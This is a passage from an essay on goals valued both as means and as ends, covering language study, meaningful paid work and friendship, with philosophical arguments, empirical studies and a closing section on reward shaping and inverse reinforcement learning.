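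A variation avoids some of these difficulties. Suppose the language school gives Ruth her certificate on the first evening, and the hospital accepts it. If she still comes back the next Tuesday, she wants something from the class besides the certificate. Unlike the removal test, this one leaves the job on offer, so it need not destroy enjoyment that depends on the job. It might still reduce her enjoyment if she liked getting closer to qualifying. She might also come back because she will need the Spanish at work.

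That last reason matters because a certificate is supposed to be evidence of a skill. If Ruth takes the certificate without studying, she loses her 4 points of enjoyment and puts much of the job's 18 points at risk, because she may get the job but be unable to tell a patient what the doctor said.

Students who let an AI model do their coursework face a similar loss. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with or without help from GPT-4. Those who used it as an ordinary chatbot got practice grades 48% higher than students without it, but scored 17% lower in an exam where nobody could use it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm. The study measured what students learned, but a student could keep the skill and still miss the pleasure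 of working something out.

Ruth can tell enjoying a class from wanting a job, so the claim that education has both kinds of value still stands. But it is hard to say how much the enjoyment is worth, because none of the economists' figures separates the enjoyment of study from the rest of college life. The prize experiments also show that any such figure would hold only for people studying under particular conditions, so a school that began paying students to read would have to measure again.

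Even a perfect measure of Ruth's enjoyment on the first evening would leave out interests she has not yet formed. If Allport's student had received credit for his compulsory subject in the first week, he would have had no reason to attend and would never have known what he missed.

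## Meaningful work that also pays

Suppose Ruth passes her examination and the hospital hires her as an interpreter. The job is a dual goal because she needs the wages and also wants to spend her days helping frightened patients understand their doctors. Say that the pay is worth 12 to her and the work itself 8, which together make up the 20 we have used for the job so far. The 8 might change if the hospital changed how it paid her, or if the patients turned out not to need her.

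### Frankfurt on why ends are useful

In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt, 2009), first published in 1992, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that ends are useful because having them gives a person something worthwhile to do. People usually think of means as useful and of ends as what the means are useful for. Frankfurt developed this argument further in later work.

1. A goal that is only a means gets all its importance from what it leads to.
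2. If all of a person's goals were means to other goals, nothing she did would really matter to her.
3. People need activity that matters to them, and they value it for itself as well as for what it produces.
4. Only a person with final ends can have such activity.
5. So final ends are useful, because they make such activity possible.

If this is right, an end is partly valuable as a means, and the work that serves it is partly valuable as an end.

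In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) grants that someone who wanted each thing only as a means to the next could keep very busy. But he says she would have no sense of genuine achievement, because she would never reach anything she wanted for its own sake. He thinks people get their final ends from love, a kind of caring that they cannot start or stop at will.

For the third step, *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love* (Moran, 2007) quotes a stronger claim from one of Frankfurt's books, that useful activity "necessarily also possesses intrinsic value" because it is useful. In Korsgaard's terms, this value is final but extrinsic, like the mink coat's, because it depends on the activity being useful.

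Moran doubts that Frankfurt can hold both this claim and the second step. If useful activity always has some value of its own, nobody's life could consist entirely of mere means, so no such life exists for Frankfurt to call empty. A man may go to work only to pay the rent, and pay the rent only to have somewhere to live, but it is hard to keep giving such reasons without reaching something he wants for itself.

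Frankfurt could reply that an activity is useful only if it leads to something that matters. In a life without final ends nothing would matter, so nothing, including being busy, would be useful. This reply makes the two claims consistent, but it doesn't answer Moran's suspicion that nobody lives without final ends. If he is right, people whose jobs feel empty still have final ends, and something else must be wrong with the jobs.

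Moran adds that final ends are common and often unimportant. Someone can play tennis purely for its own sake and still play half-heartedly. Frankfurt's account seems to need larger ends, such as a vocation that shapes a whole life, but Moran sees no argument that a good life requires one.

### Is the argument circular?

Ruth might say that her work matters because it matters for patients to understand their doctors, and that she took up that end because it gives her worthwhile work. If each reason were the whole explanation of the other, she would have explained nothing, and she could justify counting the tiles in the corridor in the same way.

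*The Paradox of the End* accepts something close to this. It argues that an end has no value in itself and matters only because it directs people's efforts while they believe it is important. People should therefore try to reach their goals, since striving makes them happy, and also try not to, since success would end the striving. But ends of this kind depend on a false belief, so a person who accepted the argument would find it hard to keep striving.

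Frankfurt can avoid the circle by saying that the patients' understanding gives Ruth's work its point, while her caring about it benefits her. He can't say that their understanding matters whether or not anyone cares about it, because he holds that things become important to people only through what they care about. But he also holds that love is not a conclusion people reach from reasons, so the explanation starts with Ruth's caring, and she doesn't care about patients in order to have something to do.

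This raises again the problem of benefits that come only to people who do not seek them. If Ruth has to care about patients for their own sake, it is hard to see how the usefulness of caring could be her reason to care.

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which. She chooses surgery because it would give her a career, and later pursues it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other goals. Once she has settled on surgery, she no longer needs to find a career, but she still has her reasons for being a surgeon. If she had wanted surgery only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to operate when she stopped caring about prestige.

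Schmidtz rejects the objection that Kate must keep pursuing surgery for the reason she chose it, which he considers an implausible claim about psychology. For example, a philosopher might encourage his own love of writing because it will help him get a university post, and still want to write after he retires.

Schmidtz's full account contains a circle. People begin with a biological drive to survive. Finding things to live for strengthens their will to survive, and survival in turn becomes a means of pursuing those things. Schmidtz thinks the circle is harmless because each link is a factual claim about people. The circle seems to explain why it is rational to find some end or other, but it does not by itself explain why Kate should choose surgery over burglary, which might absorb her just as much.

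### Lego models that someone takes apart

Frankfurt's third step is partly a claim about what people want, and economists have tested something close to it. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) counted work as meaningful if somebody acknowledged it or it had some purpose, even one the worker did not care about. They paid students for dull tasks and removed as much of this meaning as they could.

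In the first experiment, 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for pairs of the letter "s" on sheets of random letters. They earned 55 cents for the first sheet, 50 for the second, and so on down until they chose to stop. One group wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter examined each sheet and filed it. He put another group's sheets on a pile without looking at them, and fed a third group's sheets straight into a shredder.

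In the second experiment, 40 male Harvard students built identical 40-piece Lego figures, earning $2.00 for the first, $1.89 for the second, and so on. Half of them saw the finished figures accumulate on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed the same pieces back.

| Task | What happened to the finished work | Average number completed | Pay at which people stopped |
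|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | The experimenter examined and filed it | 9.0 | 15 cents (average) |
| Letters | The experimenter put it on a pile unread | 6.8 | 26 cents (average) |
| Letters | The experimenter shredded it | 6.3 | 28 cents (average) |
| Lego | It stayed on the desk | 10.6 | $1.01 (median) |
| Lego | The experimenter took it apart | 7.2 | $1.40 (median) |

The students therefore gave up money. Those whose sheets went unread could have cheated more easily, so they should have worked longer if they cared only about pay, but they stopped sooner. Almost half of those whose sheets the experimenter examined kept working until the pay reached zero.

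These figures do not measure final value directly. A student may want the approval of the person who reads the sheet, and that approval is a result of the work. In the Lego experiment, watching a stranger dismantle one's model may feel like an insult, and Ariely and colleagues point out that ordering someone to do obviously pointless work can be a way of showing who is in charge. Part of the 39-cent difference may be compensation for putting up with that. Insult is less likely to explain the whole effect, because in the letters experiment ignoring the sheets discouraged people almost as much as shredding them.

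The models were no more useful on the desk than in pieces. If Frankfurt is right that people value useful activity for itself, it seems that a slight appearance of purpose can be enough to make them value an activity.

### What people say they would give up

It is much easier to ask people what they would give up for meaningful work than to observe them giving it up. In *Accepting Lower Salaries for Meaningful Work*, Hu and Hirsh (2017) asked people for the lowest salary they would accept in a job they found personally meaningful and in one they found meaningless. The figure for the meaningful job was about a third lower. They also found, in international surveys from 2005 and 2015, that employees with more meaningful work were more likely to say they would turn down a better-paid job elsewhere.

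Nobody in these studies had to live on the lower salary. People may exaggerate how much they care about meaning, because it sounds better than caring about money, but they may also underestimate how much meaning affects them. Ariely and colleagues paid a separate group to predict the results of the Lego experiment. Most of them expected the men to build more when the figures stayed on the desk, but on average they guessed only about half the actual difference.

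The median pay at which the Lego workers stopped was 28% lower when the models they built were kept intact, close to the reduction of about a third that Hu and Hirsh found. The similarity doesn't mean much, since the first result comes from an afternoon's work for a few dollars and the second from imagined salaries.

Evidence from actual careers is harder to interpret. Comparing wages in charities and companies may mislead because the two can attract workers of different ability. If the most able people get both better pay and more interesting work, the comparison will understate how much pay they give up for the more interesting work. The economist Scott Stern reduced this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* by comparing different job offers made to the same young biologists. The offers that let them continue publishing research tended to pay less.

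Cassar and Meier (2018) reviewed the wider evidence in *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*. They conclude that features of a job other than pay substantially affect satisfaction, productivity and how much people work, but that not everyone cares about having a meaningful job. The average pay cut people take for meaningful work is therefore a poor guide to what any particular person would accept.

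### Do meaning and pay simply add up?

If the value of doing the work were a fixed bonus, a person would build another figure whenever

w + m > c

Here w is the wage for the next figure, m is what building it is worth to him apart from the wage, and c is what the time and effort are worth to him. Taking the figures apart would lower m and change nothing else. A man who builds quickly spends less time on each figure, so his c is lower, and he should build more than a slow man in either group.

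In the group whose figures stayed on the desk, quick builders built many more, with a correlation of 0.84 between speed and output. In the other group the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance. Since people get faster with practice, Ariely and colleagues also compared output with the time each man took to build his first figure, and found correlations of 0.45 and −0.27, respectively. They infer that meaning does not simply add a fixed amount to the wage, and suggest that people who find their work pointless may stop weighing time against money.

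A less dramatic explanation is that men who are quick with Lego probably tend to like it, so m may have been higher for them as long as they could keep what they built. These men then had the most enjoyment to lose when the experimenter took the figures apart. In that case w and m would still add up for each man, but m would vary between men. This is hard to rule out with 20 men in each group. Both groups also had the same pay scale, so the comparison doesn't test whether changing the wage changes m.

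*Multiple Types of Motives Don't Multiply the Motivation of West Point Cadets* (Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) provides the best-known evidence on that question. It studied 11,320 cadets who entered the United States Military Academy in nine different years. On entering, the cadets rated how much various motives had influenced their decision to attend. Some motives were internal to military service, such as wanting to train as a leader in the army, and others were instrumental, such as wanting a good job later in life. The researchers then found out which cadets became officers, which the army considered for early promotion, and which stayed beyond the five years of service they owed.

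Cadets with stronger internal motives did better on all three measures, but the advantage shrank if they also had strong instrumental motives. If the two kinds of motive reinforced each other, cadets with both should have been the most persistent. The result resembles the finding that promised certificates made nursery-school children less interested in drawing, but here the motives were the cadets' own and the outcomes took years to appear.

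However, the cadets' motives were not randomly assigned. Cadets who cared about their later careers may have had better civilian prospects from the start, or may have been less suited to the army in ways the researchers could not measure. Leaving after five years may also count as success for a cadet who came for a degree that would get him a good job. Once he has the degree, he no longer has that reason to stay, even if he enjoys soldiering as much as ever. This explains the results on early promotion less well, because a cadet gains nothing by doing badly.

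The study also measured persistence and performance, which are different from value. A cadet with both motives might get more value from West Point overall than one who only loves the army, and still be more likely to leave when a bank offers him a job. The results make it plausible that instrumental motives weaken internal ones, but they don't show that this happened in any particular cadet.

### Work that feels like an end

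Kruglanski and colleagues (2018), in *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation*, give a reason why a benefit might sometimes strengthen people's interest in an activity. They hold that people are intrinsically motivated when an activity and its goal seem to them to be one thing, which they call means-ends fusion. Fusion is stronger when the activity and the goal have often occurred together, when the activity serves only that goal and nothing else serves it, when the activity resembles the goal, and when the goal follows immediately. The stronger the fusion, the more the activity itself feels like reaching the goal.

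On this theory, interpreting should feel more like an end to Ruth than filling in appointment forms does. If her goal is for patients to understand their doctors, she can see that happen while she interprets. The forms may help patients just as much, but only weeks later and where she can't see it.

In *It's About Time*, Woolley and Fishbach (2018) tested whether the timing of a reward affects intrinsic motivation. In one study, people were more interested in watching a news programme when its benefits were described as coming sooner rather than later. In others, the researchers paid a bonus for a laboratory task either soon after it or after a delay. The earlier bonus increased intrinsic motivation more than the delayed one did, and in one experiment it also did so compared with no bonus. Larger rewards had a separate effect, which suggests that the early bonus did not increase motivation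 just by seeming more valuable.

The comparison with no bonus appears to conflict with the result for the children offered certificates, but those children already liked drawing before anyone offered them a reward.

Woolley and Fishbach also found that rewarding people earlier made them enjoy the activity itself more, but did not make them consider its outcome any more important. An activity can therefore come to feel more like an end without becoming less of a means. Intrinsic motivation is a matter of degree, but it should be measured on its own scale rather than on a single line from pure means to pure end.

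Enjoying work is also not quite the same as valuing it as an end. A courier who is paid at each door may enjoy every delivery, yet he would happily switch to washing windows if the customers paid as promptly and slightly better. The substitution test suggests that deliveries are only a means for him. Ruth would refuse a similar swap if she values interpreting for its own sake. A questionnaire that measured only how much each of them enjoyed the day would miss this difference.

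### A raise that makes a job worth less

Paid work supports the two-value claim, but its two values are not independent. Suppose the hospital begins to pay Ruth a fee for each patient. The value of her pay rises from 12 to 14, but she hurries, and the value of the work itself falls from 8 to 5. The job's total value therefore falls from 20 to 19. We can still say how much of the 19 comes from pay and how much from the work, but we would get the total wrong if we added the new 14 to the old 8.

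The 8 depends on more than her pay. If every patient in the hospital spoke perfect English, Ruth could collect the same salary for sitting in on conversations that did not need her. The job would be just as useful to her, but most of the 8 would be lost. Frankfurt's argument and the Lego experiment are both about how useful the work is to whatever it is supposed to serve, whereas the cadets' instrumental motives were about what they would get for themselves. An employer who wants Ruth to stay could therefore raise her pay or make sure she spends her day with people who need an interpreter, and the second might cost less.

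## Friendship that also brings support

A hospital has no grounds for complaint if Ruth leaves it for a job she values more, but a friend might have grounds if Ruth replaced her. Dana sat beside Ruth at the reception desk for six years, still listens to her after bad shifts, and once lent her the money for a boiler. If Ruth dropped her for somebody who listened better and lent more, Dana could fairly say that Ruth had never been much of a friend. But Ruth also wants the support, and would think less of Dana if she never gave any. Suppose the friendship is worth 10 to Ruth for its own sake and the support is worth 6.

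### Aristotle's three kinds of friendship

In Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that people love what is good, pleasant or useful. A useful thing is one that produces some good or pleasure, so only the good and the pleasant are lovable as ends. (A widely copied English translation has "the good and the useful" at this point, but the Greek word means "pleasant".)

Aristotle distinguishes three kinds of friendship. Friends of utility, such as business partners, like each other for what they get. Friends of pleasure enjoy each other's jokes or company. In the best kind, good people love each other for what they are. Aristotle says the first two kinds are friendships only "accidentally", because each person loves a benefit that someone else could have provided. These friendships tend to end when the profit or fun stops.

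In Aristotle's view, the best kind of friendship is also useful and pleasant, since good people help each other and enjoy each other's company. He therefore classifies friendships by what the friends love in each other, not by what they gain, which means Dana's loan does not make her a friend of utility.

At the start of the book, Aristotle offers something close to the removal test when he says that nobody would choose to live without friends, even if he had every other good thing. But he then gives two reasons why rich and powerful people need friends. One is that friends help them keep what they have, which makes friends sound like a means of protection. The other is that wealth is little use to a man with nobody to be kind to, which treats the friend as someone to help.

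Dana's readiness to help Ruth is part of their friendship, much as putting is part of golf. Someone who laughed at Ruth's jokes but would never go to any trouble for her would be good company but not a friend. The benefits Ruth gets are results of the friendship. If Dana drives Ruth to an interview and they get stuck in traffic, Ruth misses the interview, but the friendship is no worse for it. The drive resembles the brave soldier's action in Hirji's account of virtue. Dana does it to achieve a result, getting Ruth there on time, and doing it for Ruth's sake is part of being her friend.

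Ruth's two figures should be separated in the same way: the 6 covers what she gets from Dana's help, such as a working boiler, while the 10 includes having a friend who would help if she could.

### A hospital visit made out of duty

Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, gives a well-known reason to doubt that Ruth could pursue the friendship for the support alone. A patient is bored after a long illness, and Smith crosses town to cheer him up. When the patient thanks him, Smith replies that he is only doing his duty, or what he thinks will do the most good. The patient takes this for modesty until he realizes that Smith means it. Smith did not come because of him, and would have visited any other patient who stood to gain as much.

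Stocker criticizes ethical theories whose followers would fail to achieve what the theory holds valuable, such as pleasure or the general good, if that were their motive. The same argument can be applied to the support that friendship brings.

1. Being someone's friend consists partly in acting for that person's sake.
2. A person who acts only for the good that friendship produces does not act for the friend's sake.
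3. So she does not have the friendship.
4. So she also misses any good that only a real friendship produces.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth depends on which goods require a real friendship. If Ruth didn't care about Dana but pretended convincingly, Dana might keep lending her money and listening to her for years, so Ruth would have the support without the friendship. She would miss only the goods that require her own affection, such as looking forward to seeing Dana.

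### Railton's tennis player

Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) begins with John, a husband much like Smith. John looks after his wife Anne devotedly. When asked why, he says that people should help those they are well placed to help, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. He adds that he is fond of her, so it is no burden. Anne might still be hurt, because she and their marriage play such a small part in his reasons.

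Railton thinks people can avoid John's mistake and still care about results. He describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach tells him that to win he must devote himself to the play and think less about his performance. The player does this and comes to play more for the sake of the game. He also wins more, and he would have given up the experiment if he hadn't. He need not hide any of this from himself.

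The same could happen with friends. A "sophisticated hedonist" wants the happiest life he can have, and notices that the happiest people are loyal to their friends and do not think of them as sources of happiness. So he learns to attend to his friends for their own sake. He often acts purely for a friend, but Railton says he still meets a counterfactual condition, which is that he would not live as he does if doing so were incompatible with the happiest life available to him.

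One objection is that nobody can value a friend as an end on such a condition. Railton answers that this confuses the strength of a commitment with its structure. A man can be committed to both his wife and his child as ends, though at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict. Ordinary friendships also depend on conditions, and fade when a friend moves away or becomes dull, but Railton argues that this doesn't make friends expendable.

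Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that Railton misidentifies the source of the problem. They argue that the conditions under which a person would end a relationship help to determine what kind of relationship it is, whatever he thinks about from day to day. For example, a man might enjoy his lunches with a client and never think of money during them. They are still business lunches if he would stop inviting the client as soon as another became slightly more profitable.

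Mason (1998), in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, defends Railton by applying the condition to a person's general disposition towards friendship rather than to each friendship. A person who wants the best results, and sees that real friendships are worth having, should have a lasting disposition in favour of friendship and be ready to change it if it turns out to do harm overall. She should not be disposed to end each friendship as soon as it falls short of the best results.

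This is a better account of how friends behave. Ruth would reconsider her friendship with Dana if it made her miserable for years, and few people would think less of her for it. They would think less of her if she were ready to leave for a small gain. But Mason's answer also makes it harder to treat friendship as a means. As the disposition gets firmer, a check on results can end a particular friendship less often, and more of Ruth's reasons have to come from Dana.

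So Railton's reply shows that a person can consistently believe friendship is good only for its results and still have friends. But she can't want those friendships only for their results, because Railton's method works by giving her an end she lacked before. If Ruth followed the method, her friendship with Dana would be a dual goal. The reply doesn't show that the belief about results is true, and Railton himself rejects it. He thinks several things besides happiness have intrinsic value, and concedes that the happiest people may be those who would sometimes choose something else over happiness.

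How badly this divided outlook suits people is partly a psychological question. Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, argues that the split between motive and justification does not refute the theories Stocker attacked. Woodcock accepts that the split may still be a real psychological problem, but argues that it need not be as disruptive as the name "moral schizophrenia" suggests.

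*The Alienation Objection*, an online introduction to the debate, describes another way out, which is to treat concern for particular people as part of concern for the general good. That would help Smith, since the patient's happiness is part of the good he wants. It would not help Ruth if she wanted only support for herself, because Dana's happiness is not part of that support.

### Friends and length of life

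Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton (2010), in *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk*, give the best-known estimate of what people gain from their ties to others. They combined 148 studies that followed 308,849 people, with an average starting age of 64, for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving (95% confidence interval 42% to 59%).

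Raising the odds of survival by 50% raises the chance of survival by less than 50%. If 70 out of 100 people with weak relationships survived, their odds would be 70 to 30. Odds 50% higher would mean about 78 survivors out of 100 among people with strong relationships. That is still a large difference, which Holt-Lunstad and colleagues compare to the effect of quitting smoking.

The result varied with what the studies measured. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference in survival.

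| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Odds ratio for survival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support that people had received | 9 | 1.22 | 0.91 to 1.63 |
| Support that people believed they could get | 73 | 1.35 | 1.22 to 1.49 |
| Living with others | 17 | 1.19 | 0.99 to 1.44 |
| Several kinds of social tie combined | 30 | 1.91 | 1.63 to 2.23 |

These figures do not establish that belonging matters more than help. Only nine studies measured the help people had received, and sick people tend to need more of it, which would hide any benefit. The figures also cover spouses, relatives and clubs, not just friends, and most of the studies did not measure whether the relationships were good.

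A deeper problem is that researchers cannot randomly assign people to have friends. Illness or poverty may both isolate people and shorten their lives. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues point out that most of the studies followed people from the general community, and that participants' initial health made no clear difference to the result. But when a study reported several estimates, they used the one with the fewest statistical adjustments, which probably raised the average.

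Later studies also link social isolation to a higher death rate. *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality* followed people in the Norwegian city of Tromsø and found that the death rate was 37% higher among isolated women and 41% higher among isolated men. *Social isolation and 59 common health conditions* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used records of 489,741 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. It found a 28% higher death rate among isolated people after adjusting for age, income-related deprivation, smoking, exercise and other differences.

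Ai and colleagues counted people as isolated if at least two of three things were true: they lived alone, they saw friends or family about once a month or less, or they took part in no weekly social activity. Of the three, living alone predicted death most strongly. The researchers suggest this is because nobody is there to fetch help in an emergency. A lodger could do that as well as a friend.

They also used genes to test whether isolation causes disease. Some genetic variants are more common in isolated people, and because people inherit their variants more or less by chance, comparing people with and without these variants can mimic an experiment. The method gave little evidence that isolation causes any of the nine diseases they tested, but they did not apply it to deaths.

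Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, did apply it to deaths, also with UK Biobank data, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive. Their comparison of siblings was more informative. Isolation still predicted death within families, so shared upbringing cannot explain the whole link, though an illness affecting only one sibling could. The evidence on wellbeing was stronger, as all their methods indicated that isolation reduces happiness and the sense that life has meaning.

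Friends probably do people some good, but how many years they add is uncertain. The firmer finding is also harder to classify, because if Ruth is happier from having Dana to laugh with, part of that happiness is her enjoyment of the friendship, which the 10 already includes.

### Paying a friend back

If Stocker is right that motives matter, people should care why a friend helps them as well as how much. Clark and Mills (1979) tested a related idea in *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships*. They distinguished exchange relationships, in which people give a benefit in return for one they have received, from communal relationships, in which they give it because the other person needs it.

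In the first experiment, each of 96 male students helped a woman, who in some cases gave him something in return. Some of the men had reason to hope for a communal relationship, because the woman was single and keen to meet people. Others learned that she was married. Repayment made the men who wanted a communal relationship like her less, and those who wanted an exchange relationship like her more.

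In the second experiment, with 80 female students, the other person asked for a favour. If she had already helped them, asking made students who expected an exchange relationship like her more and those who expected a communal one like her less. If she had not helped them, asking made students who expected an exchange relationship like her less.

The students in these experiments were meeting strangers, whereas a six-year friendship can survive a prompt repayment. The experiments don't show that benefits harm friendship, since people in communal relationships regularly benefit each other. Quick repayment may matter because it reveals how the person repaying sees the relationship. Dana would be glad to get her boiler money back, but if Ruth sent her a gift voucher the morning after every long talk, Dana might wonder whether Ruth saw their talks as debts to repay.

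La Guardia and Patrick (2008) argue that kind behaviour can have several motives, and that these motives have effects of their own. Behaviour that looks friendly may fail to bring people closer.

### Serving each other's goals

Some psychologists think close relationships work because people serve each other's goals. Orehek and Forest (2016), in *When People Serve as Means to Goals*, propose that a relationship satisfies people when it has "mutual perceived instrumentality", meaning that each partner feels useful to the other's important goals and sees the other as useful to their own. On this view, a person may drift away from a friend who no longer helps.

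Fishbach (2026) argues in *Goal Support as a Central Force in Human Connection* that people form relationships with those who support their goals. She and Juliana Schroeder found that feeling known by a partner predicts satisfaction more strongly than feeling that one knows the partner. Fishbach's explanation is that people who feel known expect support.

The finding fits her theory, but it also fits the view that people want someone to care about them in particular. Ruth dreads the night shift, and she might be pleased that Dana knows this even if Dana could do nothing about it.

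Newborn babies are a harder case for the theory. Fishbach asked 148 married parents about their most powerful experience of falling in love, and a quarter chose their child. A newborn cannot help with anyone's plans, so she suggests the bond serves some other goal, such as passing on something of oneself to the next generation. A simpler explanation is that parents want the child to flourish. In that case, they have the goal for the child's sake, and the child is not a means to it.

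Orehek and Forest observe that people enjoy helping others with their goals. If Ruth helps Dana pass her driving test because it matters to Dana, Ruth is useful to Dana without using her. Mutual usefulness can therefore be a large part of friendship without making friendship a purely instrumental goal. But mutual usefulness is not enough for friendship, because two traders who despise each other may be very useful to each other and know it.

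Using people is not wrong in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of waiters, who use customers to get tips while the customers use them to get a meal. Many philosophers since Kant have objected to treating a person *merely* as a means.

### A friend who could be replaced

The removal test needs some care with friends. Suppose Dana has a stroke and can no longer drive, lend money or follow a long story. If Ruth still wants to sit with her, she values the friendship at least partly as an end. Suppose instead that Dana stays healthy but stops caring what happens to Ruth. Ruth may well lose interest, but that doesn't show that she only wanted the support, because Dana's concern for her was part of the friendship itself, rather than a result of it like the rides and loans.

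In the substitution test, a volunteer on a telephone helpline offers Ruth support worth 7 to her, while Dana's is worth 6. Ruth must choose between them, though in ordinary life she could have both. If she gave Dana up, Dana would have been only a means. If she refused, she might be a true friend, or she might just doubt that the volunteer's support would do her as much good.

That doubt has some basis. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues note that most experiments in providing support have relied on strangers, with mixed results, and suggest that helping patients draw on people they already know may work better. A selfish person who had read this research might therefore keep her old friends only for the sake of her health.

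A sharper test would offer Ruth a new friend in Dana's place, equally funny, loyal and fond of her, but slightly more helpful. Somebody who cared about friendship for its own sake, but not about Dana, would accept. Ruth would probably refuse, because it was Dana who sat beside her for six years. Railton remarks that friends are part of friendship, and so are not a means of achieving it. A new friend would be part of a different friendship, so this test, unlike one about support alone, can show whether Ruth values Dana.

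### Advice to see more of a friend

Suppose Ruth's assistant tries to help her benefit from the research on mortality. It schedules a call to Dana every Thursday, labels the call "social support", and reminds Ruth to return each favour within a week. Ruth begins to treat the calls like visits to the gym. Dana notices, confides in her less and stops offering to help. The friendship falls from 10 to 6 and the support from 6 to 4, so the total falls from 16 to 10. The support depended on Ruth not seeking it, as with one of Elster's by-products.

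How often this happens is unknown. Clark and Mills showed that repayment can reduce liking between strangers, but they did not study people who made friends for their health. Some support also survives a selfish motive, as Ruth's support would if she acted well enough. Railton's tennis player followed his coach's advice in order to win, but came to love the game.

The coach succeeded because he directed the player's attention to the tennis. An assistant could do the same for Ruth by keeping Thursday evening free, or by reminding her that Dana gets her scan results that day. Either would make Ruth more likely to call, and the reminder also gives her a reason to call that is about Dana. If Ruth asks why the assistant does this, it can truthfully tell her that friends are probably good for her health, but it shouldn't say so in the reminder.

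## Whether a person's choices reveal what is a means and what is an end

An assistant that sees Ruth call Dana every Thursday does not know whether Ruth wants Dana's company, Dana's help, or both. It could ask Ruth, but most methods for learning what people want start from their choices.

A formal model of choice can easily represent a goal that is both a means and an end as a state that has a high reward and also leads to further rewards. But it is hard for an observer to tell how much of each there is, because a person who chooses well goes by the total of the two, the state value.

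### One set of choices, many readings

Suppose Nina has just left school and can either study nursing or take an outside offer from a shop. After studying, she can take a hospital job or leave nursing for something else. To keep the sums simple, later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Here are two readings of how much she values each thing for its own sake.

| | Studying | Hospital job | Leaving nursing | Outside offer |
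|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 0 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Reading B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Studying is only a means on reading A, but on reading B it is a dual goal, since Nina enjoys it and it also leads to the job. On both readings, studying and then taking the job is worth 10 in total, studying and then leaving is worth 8, and the shop is worth 7, so Nina studies and takes the job. Both readings also give the same margins, since she prefers studying to the shop by 3 and later prefers the job to leaving by 2.

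The margins matter because people do not always pick their best option. In a standard model, they pick it more often the further ahead it is. With one common setting of that model, both readings predict that about 88% of students like Nina will take the hospital job once they have studied, so observing that choice would not show which reading is right, however many students were observed.

Nina's choices also fit more than two readings, because studying could be worth any number x to her if the job is worth 10 − x and leaving is worth 8 − x. If x is 10, she loves studying and the job is worth nothing to her. If x is −5, she hates studying and puts up with it for a job worth 15. Her choices so far are consistent with studying being a mere means, a mere end or anything in between.

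Suppose the hospital offers her the job without the study. On reading A she accepts, because the job alone is worth 10 to her and the shop is worth 7. On reading B she prefers the shop, because the job alone is worth only 6. She accepts if x is below 3, and an observer who could vary the shop's offer could work out x more exactly. This is the formal version of giving Ruth her certificate on the first evening and seeing whether she comes back.

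### Reward shaping

Engineers often give a learning program extra rewards for making progress, and this can go wrong if the program starts collecting the extra rewards instead of finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. One assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the program moves from a state s to a state s', it receives the extra reward

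γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever the program gains by entering a state, it gives back on leaving, so the best way to act stays the same. The course notes *Reward Shaping* show that the margins between actions stay the same as well.

The two readings of Nina differ in just this way. If having studied has a potential of 4 and everything else has a potential of 0, she gains 4 when she starts studying and loses 4 when she moves on, whether to the hospital or to something else. Adding this gain and loss to reading A gives reading B.

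Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the best policy in every environment. This is consistent with the new job offer separating A from B, because their extra rewards are attached to moves between states. If Nina goes straight to the hospital, she never enters or leaves the state of having studied, so the job is still worth 10 and she accepts it, just as on reading A. On reading B, the job itself is worth 6 however she gets it. Shaping and reading B coincide only while studying is the only way to get the job.

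They also proved a converse. Unless one assumes more about the environment, any change to the rewards other than shaping or rescaling may alter the best policy. Not every such change would alter it in Nina's case. Raising the shop's reward from 7 to 8, for example, would narrow the margin but leave her best choices the same.

### What it takes to recover the rewards

Ng and colleagues started with a reward and asked how one could change it safely. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, instead infers rewards from behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) asked how far this can succeed with perfect data. They assumed an observer who knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each state, what each action leads to, how much the person discounts the future and how random the person's choices are.

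Even this observer cannot find the rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that one can pick any state values at all, and there will be exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed choices:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s, a) v(s')

Here f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, π(a|s) is how often she takes that action in that state, and λ measures the randomness of her choices. The chosen state values are v, and the sum is their average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities T.

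Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The probabilities of the three actions in each state add up to 1, so her behaviour gives only two independent facts per state, or 20 in total. One number per state remains unknown. A person who never made a mistake would reveal even less. Such a person's behaviour would fit a reward of zero for everything, since every action would then be equally good.

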